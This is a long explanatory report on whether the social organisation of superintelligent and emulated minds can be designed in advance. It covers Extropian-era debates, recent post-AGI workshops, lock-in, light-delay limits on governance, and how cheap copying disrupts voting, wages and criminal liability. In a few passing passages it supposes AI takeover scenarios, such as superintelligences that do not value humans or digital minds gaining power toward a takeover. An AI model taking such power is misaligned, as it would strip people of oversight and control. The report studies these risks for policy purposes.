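# Can the social organisation of advanced or transhuman agents be designed in advance?

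## What is being asked, and how did the question arise?

The social organisation of a group is the set of rules and standing relations by which its members share resources, make joint decisions and settle disputes. It includes constitutions, markets, families and courts, which all developed among people whose abilities fall within a fairly narrow range. Since the 1990s a small number of writers have asked what would happen if that range became far wider, because machines came to think better than any person or people found ways to raise their own intelligence. They have also asked whether people today can design suitable arrangements in advance.

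The programmer Hal Finney posed a concrete version of the question in *Liberal democracy in a transhuman world*, a message to the Extropians e-mail list on 9 September 2000. He supposed that the future would not be the libertarian or private-law world that many of the list's readers hoped for, and asked whether modern liberal democracy could work in a transhuman world instead. Some people would make themselves superintelligent, and machines would vary just as much, from a strategic economic planner to the program that buys a restaurant's supplies. A government that tries to even out people's chances would have to decide which of these beings qualify for welfare payments, whether a wealthy man may buy himself extra intelligence, and how to tax someone clever enough to evade the regulations.

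Later that month, in *Re: Some thoughts on Politics* (2000), Finney thought laissez-faire was most likely to work. He wondered what a minimum wage could mean across a continuum of intelligences, or what social equality could mean where some beings think millions of times faster than others.

Eugene Leitl (2000) replied to the first message within six hours and found the idea funny. He thought asking whether a given political system would survive such a change made about as much sense as discussing the importance of the internal combustion engine in the 33rd century. He doubted that restaurants, purchasing or even the economy would still exist as concepts. He said nobody yet had any idea what problems would arise, so he advised concentrating on the present.

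Leitl did not quite follow his own advice, because in the same message he predicted that the speed of light would limit the size of any hierarchy. A mind that thinks very fast experiences a signal's travel time as a long wait, so a central authority could not coordinate its distant parts, much as slow communication constrained the Roman and Chinese empires. Whether or not he was right, he reached this claim about the social organisation of very advanced minds without knowing what such minds would want. Other members of the list were more willing to speculate. Robin Hanson (2000), an economist, expected old political systems to survive with faster ones added beside them, and Greg Burch (2000), a lawyer, thought some general principles of politics would persist.

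### The Extropians and their vocabulary

Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, and a friend writing as T. O. Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They printed fifty copies, according to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*. The e-mail list followed in 1991. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and Extropians wanted more of it, in the form of longer lives, greater intelligence and expansion into space. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in these debates, wrote that the list was perhaps more important than the group's conferences. He named Finney and Hanson among its more thoughtful regulars, along with Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden.

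Bostrom also recalled a clear libertarian flavour in the early movement, which explains why Finney began by setting libertarianism aside. But in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (1997), More told Bostrom that the group's principles had never included libertarianism, or any specific belief about the best political institutions, as a defining idea.

In this report, a transhuman agent is a person or machine with mental abilities well beyond the present human range. This could be an enhanced human, a sufficiently capable AI system, or a mind-upload that has been improved or greatly sped up. (Uploading means scanning a particular brain in detail, reconstructing its network of neurons in software and running the result. The working copy is called an emulation.) A superintelligence is a transhuman agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. This definition is more useful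 for questions of social organisation than the looser one used by the futurist FM-2030, who took "transhuman" to mean a "transitional human" and counted plastic surgery and a globetrotting lifestyle among the signs.

When Finney wrote, all of this was speculation by hobbyists. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. It treats AGI as one point on a continuum that runs through superintelligence to a theoretical upper limit.

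People often conflate two ideas under the word "singularity". Bostrom traces one to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, in which he and John von Neumann discussed accelerating technology and a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The other comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task, and that the process would repeat. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas in 1993. The term now means the point at which minds smarter than humans exist and, on some accounts, human forecasting fails. Leitl's reply to Finney depends entirely on the claim that forecasting fails. Good's argument doesn't establish that claim, since a rapid rise in intelligence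 could leave some features of society quite predictable and others completely unpredictable.

### Four things somebody might design

When Finney asks about welfare payments, he is asking for the details of a final form of society, a permanent arrangement that specifies owners, voters and entitlements. This kind of design requires more knowledge of the future inhabitants than any other, and Leitl's objection is strongest against it. Nobody can say what a restaurant's purchasing program should receive without knowing whether there will be restaurants.

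A base layer is a less demanding design, a small set of enforced rules under which many different social arrangements can exist. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, rejected plans for "the perfect society" and preferred an open, evolving framework in which individuals and groups would form whatever institutions they liked. Even rigid hierarchies could exist inside it, provided that members were free to leave. The designer of such a framework need not know what anyone will want, but must know that somebody can enforce the right to leave, including against members much cleverer than the enforcer. Finney's example of the ingenious tax evader raises the same problem.

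One could also leave the form of organisation open and design a procedure for choosing it later. That means settling who takes part, how they decide, what they must learn first and how they can reverse a mistake. The amendment clause of a constitution is a small example. A procedure commits nobody to an outcome, but somebody still has to decide in advance who counts as a member, including whether a purchasing program gets a vote.

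Or one could aim for an intermediate state, a condition of the world in the next few decades that makes better choices likely later. The philosopher William MacAskill calls one version of this a viatopia. Such a state succeeds if it leaves society on a good course, even if all its institutions later disappear.

The line between a blueprint and a framework is not sharp, since a base layer that nobody can ever amend is a final form as far as those rules go. The distinction still matters, because in much of the argument on this subject one person attacks a blueprint while another defends a framework. *Liberalism Forever (2026)* is partly a complaint about a similar confusion. It criticises writers on the far future for neglecting institutional dynamics, and suggests that choosing the right future institutions may matter more than imagining the best end state.

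### What "no fixed points" could mean

A common objection to all such designs is that social structure has no fixed points. A fixed point is an arrangement that, once reached, reproduces itself. If *s* is how a society is organised now and *F*(*s*) is how it will be organised a generation later, then *s* is a fixed point when *F*(*s*) = *s*. A fixed point need not be good, since a tyranny that reliably trains its own successors also meets this definition.

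A fixed point also differs from an equilibrium, which is a state in which no agent would gain by changing its conduct alone. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain because anyone who switched alone would risk a crash. An equilibrium can break down if the conditions that make it beneficial slowly change. An arrangement can also reproduce itself for centuries through habit even though some people would gain by defecting from it.

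With that in hand, "no fixed points" turns out to cover three claims:

- Nothing lasts. Whatever society reaches, *F* moves it on to something else.
- Many things could last. *F* has numerous fixed points, and accident or early choice determines which of them society ends up in.
- Nothing is best. However long arrangements last, no single one comes out on top when agents want different things. This is a claim about how to rank values of *s*, and *F* doesn't enter into it.

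People slide between these, although each leads to very different practical advice. If nothing lasts, working on a final form is wasted effort, but an intermediate state may still be worth having. If many things could last, early design matters more than almost anything else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take roughly that position in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that advanced AI could make extremely stable institutions possible, that these could pursue any of a wide variety of values, and that significant influence over the long-run future is therefore possible. Their subject is lock-in, a state in which some feature of society becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. They don't see it purely as a danger, since the long-run survival of liberal democracy may also require certain kinds of stability. If nothing is best, a designer can't find an ideal arrangement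 but can still rule out those that nearly everybody would hate.

### What "premature" could mean

The other common reply is that the question is premature. Leitl mostly argued that nobody can answer it now because we can't yet know the relevant facts. A single well-supported result about how transhuman agents must organise themselves would refute the general form of this claim, and Leitl's own point about light and hierarchy is a candidate.

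A more cautious critic says we should leave the question to those who can answer it better, which some writers call punting. Later people will know more, and minds more capable than ours may be better at this kind of question. This argument could hold even if we can make decent progress today. Unlike Leitl's version, though, it assumes that the question will stay open until the better-informed arrive, and that they will care about giving an answer that suits the people who waited.

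The last version of the objection is that an early answer does harm. More's *Principles* supports this by arguing that changes to complex systems bring unintended consequences, which is why More wanted piecemeal, voluntary reform and many experiments at once, with no centrally imposed plan. But a bad constitution for the year 2100 hurts nobody if it is only published as an essay, though it could do a great deal of damage if machines enforced it without pause. The objection therefore applies mainly to binding people to an answer early, and only weakly to thinking about the question early.

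### The question since 2025

A small research community now works on Finney's problem. On 14 July 2025 David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, held a workshop on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria" alongside a large machine-learning conference. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) lists Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit as his fellow organisers. In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025) the organisers said they hoped to learn what roles humans could play after AGI, and which positive equilibria are stable, "if any". They also asked whether future civilisations have several basins of attraction. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a system drifts towards the same end, so they were asking, in the terms of dynamical systems, whether "many things could last".

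Some of the talks would have suited the old list. Richard Ngo argued that because future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence, we should aim for healthy unequal relationships, like the one between parent and child. Morgan MacInnes argued that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied to MacInnes with a model from evolutionary game theory in which an equilibrium that maintains citizens' welfare exists if there are only two states.

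After the workshop, Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests still count after AGI. The best plan on offer, he thought, was basically "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". This is one organiser's judgement after a single day of talks, not a survey of all existing proposals, and most of the talks ran under ten minutes, judging by the recordings listed in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. But Duvenaud had every reason to report success, and he worried instead that the event would make it look as though experts were calmly handling the situation. He disagreed with Leitl on one point, writing that the world will change massively but that the main forces at work are not a total mystery.

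The plan he described combines a procedure for choosing later (ask the AI) with one piece of a base layer (property). Duvenaud doubts both, as he explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He assumes there that AI systems faithfully do what their operators want, but says good advice might still not be enough, because everyone can see a disaster coming and fail to coordinate against it, as with the approach of a world war. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI systems that would help them organise against the government. As for property, he thinks Western states have protected it, along with personal freedom, for two or three centuries because free and productive people made those states grow. That reason disappears when machines do the work. The argument about property depends on a contestable reading of history, in which states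 protected these things mainly because citizens were useful, and law, habit and moral conviction mattered rather little.

Two more workshops followed. The second was in San Diego on 3 December 2025. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025) assumed that AI will transform society and that people will be able to control it or align it with their aims, and asked what comes next. Sandberg, the former Extropian regular, was on the draft programme. The third, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, framed the question almost as Finney had. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026), it would ask what good stable states we might hope to reach and which assumptions about civilisation AGI will break.

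Duvenaud made this complaint over a year ago, and at least one group has since tried to answer it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a year-by-year scenario up to 2040 in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote part of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves as they naturally would. The scenario therefore describes a goal that may not be reached.

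Others still see a gap. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that the technology industry has many positive visions for its machines but none for its institutions. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz surveys the alternatives to letting AI systems take charge and finds all of them unstable or worse, except not building superintelligent AI.

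## Can anything be worked out about a society of minds far beyond ours?

Anyone who proposes rules for transhuman agents must assume something about how they would behave. If nobody can know this, all such proposals fail. Vernor Vinge made the best-known version of this argument at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the arrival of minds smarter than ours as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

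Vinge drew some of his evidence from his fellow science fiction writers. The technically careful ones had once set their unimaginable futures millions of years ahead, but now, he said, they felt "an opaque wall across the future" quite close by. But someone designing a constitution needs much less detail than a novelist, who has to invent what particular characters think and say.

Vinge's better argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs very fast. A strongly superhuman mind also thinks in ways we could not match however much time we had, much as a thousand years of dog thoughts would probably never add up to a human insight. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit a problem. A society of such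 minds might have no definite number of members. He thought even our ideas of good and evil rely on minds being separate and unchanging, with limited communication between them.

Yet in the same essay Vinge predicted that competition between nations and firms would defeat any ban on building such minds, and that minds of roughly human ability would survive as components of larger ones.

### What a human brain cannot represent

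In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a self-taught AI theorist in his late teens, tried to explain why the wall should exist. He described two barriers to understanding, which he called complexity and simplicity.

The complexity barrier was a reply to Damien Sullivan, another Extropian. Sullivan had argued that a person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation a machine can, so nothing a superintelligence does is beyond us in principle. Yudkowsky answered that carrying out the steps is different from understanding them. He imagined a process whose output no machine with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> internal states could produce. A person could work through it step by step without ever grasping what the whole was doing, because a human brain has only about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses.

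Yudkowsky's example works because he stipulated that no smaller machine could carry out the process. The process therefore has no short description, and just writing down its rules would take more room than a brain has. Comparing the number of states with the number of synapses would not be enough by itself, because a brain with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses can be in vastly more than 10<sup>18</sup> configurations.

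Yudkowsky doubted that real superintelligences would bother with anything so large. He relied on a weaker claim, that a clever enough mind could write short programs so dense that a person could read every line and still miss the important facts about the whole. This is a plausible conjecture about human limits, but he had no proof of it. He also conceded that the outward behaviour of such minds might follow a few simple rules, and said he might even bet on it. That concession is important here because social organisation is mostly outward conduct. For example, one can know that two firms honour their contracts without knowing how either makes its decisions.

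### What goes when the foundations go

Yudkowsky's simplicity barrier is a more serious problem for anyone designing institutions. He argued that most features of human life are historical accidents, and that we imagine the future by keeping most of them and changing a few. A superintelligence would have no reason to work that way, since it could rebuild everything from scratch. He compared this to programming, where a small insight leads to a patch but a large one can send an entire program to the "Obsolete" folder.

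He named three foundations that he expected to disappear:

- Evolution, because superintelligent design would do better.
- Everyday physics, because it wastes matter. A basketball in flight uses an enormous number of particles to work out one simple curve, and the same particles could be computing.
- Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Yudkowsky traced the social emotions to it, and most of human society to those emotions.

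He thought that even a small change at the bottom would grow as it worked its way up, until nothing at our level remained. People who stayed as they were, in a protected enclave, could keep their way of life, but they would be living outside the society whose organisation is in question.

Game theory is the weak item in the list. Resentment and gratitude may well be human peculiarities that help us deal with people whose intentions we can't see, but the mathematics is more general. If several agents want different things and there isn't enough energy for all of them, each one's best choice may depend on the others' choices, whatever the agents are made of. Yudkowsky partly saw this, since he asked whether there would still be limited resources, or even more than one separable agent, but his barrier applies fully only if conflict disappears.

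He believed that questions of morality are questions of truth, and therefore that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discard arbitrary goals and adopt the correct ones. He gave an 85 per cent chance that this becomes certain above some level of intelligence, at least for machines that people could design. He thought it only "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences would end up with arbitrary goals, such as those their programmers had given them.

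Bostrom attacked this premise that December, in an exchange quoted by Yudkowsky (1998), arguing that some very intelligent people are also very wicked and that nobody had shown why higher intelligence should rule out wickedness. Yudkowsky later gave the premise up. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he wrote that he had simply assumed that any mind able to work out a "should" would be bound by it. His essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* explains why this assumption is wrong. Minds are physical systems, and for any system that responds to an argument in one way, somebody could specify a very similar system that responds differently.

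The retraction doesn't affect the complexity barrier, but it badly weakens the simplicity barrier. If intelligence doesn't determine goals, a superintelligence might preserve parliaments or marriage because it values them, or because its makers did. We can no longer predict that all such institutions will vanish, but we can't predict that they will last either, since equally capable minds could want almost anything. Knowing what the future inhabitants want would help us predict their institutions much more than knowing how intelligent they are.

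### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A much older argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. The philosopher Karl Popper made it in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the belief that history follows laws social scientists can use to forecast it. He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict that growth, so we can't predict the future course of history.

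The argument depends mainly on the claim that future knowledge is unpredictable. Anyone who could state today the content of a theory that scientists will first discover in 2100 would already have that theory. Popper argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and that the same is true of a whole society of predictors. A society of superintelligences would presumably learn faster than any society so far. Its discoveries would then influence more of its history, and by Popper's argument more of that history would be unpredictable.

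Popper said that his argument rules out forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge can affect the outcome. An economist can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. But nobody can predict that those conditions will arise if this depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

### How much understanding is enough?

The Extropians debated Vinge's wall in 1998. Robin Hanson organised the debate and invited 34 people to comment (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion ran on the e-mail list from 6 to 20 September.

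Hal Finney contributed a message, first posted in July, about the common claim that we would understand posthumans no better than insects understand us. A butterfly has no theory of human beings, but it flees from large moving animals, including people who try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off us for as long as anyone knows. Their behaviour fits the few facts about people that matter to them. Finney suggested that we might likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without following their thoughts.

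This is a good answer to the claim that we can know nothing, but it is less reassuring as a guide to policy. Butterflies flee large animals because over many generations the ones that didn't were eaten, and we have no such history with superintelligences. Insects also fare worst where human purposes matter most, as when locusts meet insecticide, which their instincts don't prepare them for.

Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, objected to the insect comparison itself. He argued that if the important facts about future minds were beyond us, this would be a terrible failing of the sciences of mind, which already have many useful concepts for classifying the minds of people, animals and computers. He thought we could use these concepts to imagine many possible minds, ask when somebody could build each kind and would want to, and work out which kinds competition would favour. The details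 would become uncertain as the possibilities multiplied, as in any forecast, but he saw no reason to expect a point beyond which we could foresee nothing. He admitted to having been "seduced" by the apparent generality of human language and computation, but thought that enough people with enough time could understand nearly anything important.

Hanson's remark about enough people is a partial answer to Yudkowsky, because groups already manage things that no member fully understands. Nobody knows everything about how an airliner works, but its engineers divided it into parts that individuals could understand. A superintelligence would not have to do the same. Hanson's confidence depends on its designs dividing up this way, and whether they would is an open question.

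By 7 September Vinge had softened his position. He had mostly satisfied Hanson that he didn't literally mean "unknowable", and was speaking of progress that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. In *Singularity* (1998), a message of that date, Hanson said they still disagreed mainly about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of technical progress could produce a world we can hardly imagine, but Vinge expected such a world within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson saw little evidence that faster processors would speed up progress that much. Growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains got no faster, and computers had become much faster over the past century without much increase in growth.

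Nine years later, Yudkowsky distinguished Vinge's thesis about unpredictability from the thesis of an intelligence explosion, which he supported. He did so in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an AI research group he helped to found. The strong form of Vinge's thesis is that you must play as well as a chess computer such as Deep Blue to know where it will move. This is true, but Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, even though they could not have matched it at chess. *Vingean uncertainty*, a reference article, explains that we can predict the consequences of such a machine's moves better than the moves themselves.

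The chess example is less helpful for predicting a society. If Deep Blue plays an identical copy of itself, knowing that each will try to win is not enough to predict the winner. You can still expect a legal game, but only because somebody outside the game fixed the rules and enforces them. In a society of superintelligences, the members may change the rules themselves. To predict those rules from the members' goals, one must also know how their powers compare and what each could do if the others refused to agree.

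### Forecasting from a single assumption

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson carried out the programme he had defended. He assumed one new technology, cheap emulations of human brains, and asked what standard results from economics and other established fields imply about a world that has it. He didn't try to predict later discoveries. He assumed strong competition and little effective regulation as a baseline.

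Hanson's reasoning about wages shows how the method works. An employer who needs another worker can copy an emulation that already has the skills. While a worker earns more than the hardware costs to run, somebody gains by making another copy, so the supply of workers grows until wages fall almost to that cost. Hanson worked out many other features in a similar way, including crowded cities where fast emulations live close together so that they can talk without long delays. Each conclusion is only probable, and depends on emulations being cheap and on other conditions holding.

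Because the method is explicit, critics can say which step they reject. The most obvious problem is Hanson's starting assumption that emulations would arrive before other kinds of machine matched human ability. Developers have since built very capable AI systems by training them on data, and nobody has produced a working emulation of a human brain. This makes the scenario less likely to describe our future, but it doesn't weaken the inference about wages, which would apply to any worker that is cheap to copy.

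Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in 2016, thought Hanson had left the emulations too human. Hanson needs them to resemble us because his evidence about work, status and friendship comes from people. If someone can edit an emulation to want only work, that evidence no longer applies. Hanson replies that brains are so tangled that useful edits will be hard to make, at least at first, and that the era he describes might last only one or two calendar years.

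Another economist, Bryan Caplan, accepted emulations and competition but predicted a different society. He argued that owners would choose the most docile minds to copy, so the emulations would in effect be slaves. Hanson expected something closer to a labour market. Economists can use supply and demand to work out what happens to the price of labour, but to work out who owns the labourer they also need a premise about law and power. How to organise such a society is largely a question about that premise.

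All this rests on a dispute about which generalisations to trust outside the conditions in which people tested them. The dispute runs through the published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, where Hanson's chapter "Abstraction, Not Analogy" is followed by Yudkowsky's "Whence Your Abstractions?". An economic regularity that has held only among human brains might fail among other minds. A more secure test case would not depend on any facts about brains.

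### How far a signal can travel

Leitl's remark about light is such a case. He gave no figures in his reply to Finney in *Liberal democracy in a transhuman world*, but the delay is easy to calculate. Light takes *d*/*c* to travel a distance *d*, where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second. To a mind that thinks *s* times faster than a person, the wait feels *s* times longer, or *sd*/*c*.

| One-way signal | By the clock | As felt at 1,000 times human speed | As felt at 1,000,000 times human speed |
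|---|---|---|---|
| Half the Earth's circumference | 0.07 seconds | 67 seconds | 18.5 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days |
| Earth to Neptune | about 4 hours | over 5 months | over 450 years |

These are minimum times. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, and a question and its answer take twice as long as a single message. A beam sent straight through the Earth to the opposite side would save only a little over a third of the time needed to go around.

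The calculation survives each of the sceptical arguments. It doesn't require us to represent what the minds are thinking, so the complexity barrier is irrelevant. It also meets Yudkowsky's own test, that any argument about life after the Singularity must be explainable from scratch to a machine with no human assumptions. His complaint about everyday physics was that objects such as basketballs waste matter, and he assumed that nothing travels faster than light. Popper's argument does allow that a future physicist might overturn relativity, so the limit holds only if relativity is right about signals, which is about as safe an assumption as anyone can make.

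The delay limits government less than Leitl suggested. The Roman and Chinese empires he cited lasted for centuries even though official letters took weeks. For minds a million times faster than ours, a message across the Earth would seem to take 18.5 hours, which is quick by Roman standards. So the delay doesn't prevent a single government of the Earth. It is far more serious across the Solar System, where a petitioner on Neptune would wait more than 900 years of felt time for a reply from a capital on Earth.

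Even this could be avoided if officials ran slowly or everyone lived close together. Distant agents could also follow the same plan without exchanging messages, and Leitl allowed for something like this when he restricted part of his claim to cases with no "global synchronizing principle". Merging into a single mind wouldn't help, though. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an essay by an early member of the Extropian list, points out that a mind spread over a large volume can't "be of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation.

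### Limits and conditional statements

Popper observed that every law of nature can be put as a claim that something can't be done, such as carrying water in a sieve, and he wanted social scientists to look for similar claims that would help with piecemeal reform. A designer who knows such a limit can reject some plans without knowing which is best. Leitl's limit, for example, rules out any constitution that needs minds around Neptune that run a million times faster than ours to hold a live debate with colleagues on Earth.

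There are probably more limits of this kind to discover. Michael Nielsen, a physicist whom Hanson invited to the 1998 debate, pointed out that two groups proved in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, and did not need to foresee any future technology to establish a limit on it. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could say how political and economic institutions would evolve.

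Conditional statements can take us further than limits, but their conclusions hold only if their conditions do. Burch had something similar in mind when he told Leitl that some principles of traffic analysis apply equally to Roman roads and to the networks that might carry a superintelligence's thoughts. Even Yudkowsky relied on conditionals in 1998, a few pages before he declared the Singularity beyond our comprehension. He wrote that we die if superintelligences need our atoms and don't value us, and that we become like them if they value us and are willing to upgrade us by force. He had no idea which conditions would hold, but the statements were still useful because they identified the facts people should try to influence.

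A historical pattern is a weaker guide than either. In 2000, Hanson predicted that new political systems would grow up around the old ones. He pointed out that culture had developed while brains stayed much the same, and that democracies had added elected bodies before taking power from their kings. That gives some reason to expect the same again, but it becomes a proper conditional only when somebody says why the old parts survived, for instance because replacing them was difficult or risky, and whether that reason would still apply to minds that can redesign themselves.

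Nobody can forecast unconditionally which institutions such a society will have, or say which of them its members would prefer. Both depend on goals that no agent has yet been given and on discoveries that nobody has made. Finney's question about the restaurant's purchasing program still has no answer, though we can put a lower bound on how long the program would have to wait for a reply from the welfare office.

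## Which institutions depend on facts about people that may change?

Elections, wages and prisons work partly because of things people can't do. A voter can't become two voters overnight, and a convict can't serve her sentence while a copy of her stays free. Constitutions rarely mention such facts, because until now nobody has needed to. A designer may not know which of these facts will stop being true among transhuman agents, but can still work out what would happen to a particular institution if one did.

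In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard named three assumptions behind the social contract, the unwritten bargain under which people accept common rules: all humans have roughly equal intelligence, they share values as part of human nature, and their life spans are limited and equal. He expected new technologies to make all three false. He did not list copying, which would probably disrupt elections sooner than the changes he named.

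### Copying and the vote

Suppose a town has 1,010 voters, ten of whom are emulations who always agree with one another. Each emulation, old or new, can copy itself once a day, and the law gives every copy a vote at once. The ten become 20 after one day, 640 after six and 1,280 after seven, so within a week they outvote the other 1,000. They need only the money to run 1,270 more minds and don't have to persuade anyone.

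One person, one vote has stopped anyone from buying a majority because new voters take so long to make. A participant in *Ideas wanted*, a forum discussion about democracy among emulations, notes that you may have children and teach them your values, but they can't vote for 18 years. If minds can be copied cheaply, a democracy can no longer give its citizens equal votes, let them reproduce freely and also prevent anyone from buying a majority. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the production.

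*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies, or that the state might ration permits to reproduce. Forum participants proposed dividing votes in a similar way and adding a waiting period.

| Rule | The faction's votes after seven days | What the rule presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy votes at once | 1,280 | Copying is slow or expensive |
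| Copies divide the original's vote | 10 | A full record of who descends from whom |
| Copies vote after a waiting period | 10, rising to 1,280 when the period ends | Copies come to disagree with the original |
| Each original may make one copy | 20 | Control of all hardware that can run a mind |

Dividing a vote among copies keeps the faction at ten votes, however fast its members copy themselves. But a copy who has lived apart for fifty years and now disagrees with the original would still have only 1/128 of a vote because of what an ancestor did in one week. A rich faction could also commission new minds that share its opinions but descend from no voter, and a record of lineages would not link them to the faction.

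A limit on copying avoids both problems if somebody can enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman accept that enforcement means governing what happens on any hardware able to house a mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could look at everything, report only whether there is a crime, and then discard its memories. A critic in the forum thought licensing would lead to either a huge majority of copies without votes or an underworld of illegal copies that the government brutally represses.

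Those copies did nothing wrong by coming into existence. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, whose mind is much like an adult human's but who may not vote, own property or make contracts. The paper argues that these restrictions plausibly wrong her, because rational agents have an interest in having a say over the arrangements they live under. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people the right to own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights would make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power.

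### Copying and the wage

As a second illustration, with invented figures, suppose law firms pay $400 a day for a contract lawyer and an emulated lawyer costs $20 a day to run. By Hanson's reasoning in *The Age of Em*, people would keep copying the emulated lawyer until the fee fell close to $20. Human lawyers who need $100 a day for food and rent would have to find other work once the fee fell below that amount.

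The contract lawyer example comes from Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), written 22 years before that book. He showed that the process needs little cooperation. Even if nearly every emulated lawyer refused to make copies, fees would still collapse if a few accepted, because their copies could do all the work in the trade. A copy might agree to start life in debt for its own hardware if it found such a life worth living. Lenders would seek out people who feel that way, and the population would soon consist mostly of minds that value life even when it is hard or short.

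A minimum wage of $200 would protect the pay of whoever had a job, but it wouldn't limit the number of copies looking for one. A basic income has a similar problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds qualify for it and multiply quickly, an equal payment must shrink towards what a digital mind needs, which is less than a human needs. If officials instead spend the money where it does most good, they may find that the amount that keeps a human alive for a day would keep a digital mind alive for a year.

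Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about any AI that can replace human labour across all kinds of work. If production also needs something scarce that investment can't quickly supply, each extra worker adds less output than the one before, and wages could fall below what a person needs to survive.

Hanson thought nearly everyone could still come out ahead, since total wealth would rise while wages fell, and people who owned shares or land could stop working and grow richer. This works only if people acquire such assets before their wages fall and the law keeps protecting owners whose labour nobody needs. Duvenaud doubts the second condition. If politicians had to act, Hanson advised them to tax copies and compensate the losers, though he admitted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

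### Which copy is responsible?

Hanson asked in 1994 which copies should be punished when one of them commits a crime. He suggested that courts could hold all of them liable, fining them where possible, and let each family of copies insure itself.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain why no single rule about whom to punish is always right. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets blamed for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both are satisfied whenever either one prospers, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes, and a court must punish both. The law therefore has to group minds by their shared goals, which courts can't observe directly.

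Their remedy is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property and make contracts, and only acts bearing its digital certificate would count as its own. Since AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, the systems in charge would share control only with others that have the same goals, and badly run companies would go broke. In time each A-corp should behave like a single agent with stable goals, so fines can deter it. This assumes that AI systems can't easily get resources any other way.

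*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can currently create further agents without any registration, and that the person legally responsible for them may not know they exist.

A company is also the wrong kind of legal person for some purposes. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish persons the law creates, such as companies, from persons it merely recognises, such as human beings. Recognition brings rights to life and to freedom from slavery, which an A-corp wouldn't give the minds inside it. But the United Nations defines legal identity as something an authority confers after a birth and retires with a death certificate, and birth and death are hard to identify for a mind that can be copied and later restored.

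### Merging and editing

Even a perfect record of agents' lineages is hard to use if agents can merge. If a murderer merges with an innocent friend, imprisoning the murderer also imprisons the friend. If two voters merge, the result has either two votes, which lets a group gain power by absorbing people, or one, which means a citizen loses a vote. The rule of one person, one vote also requires counting persons, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, doubt that there is any clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can split and merge at will.

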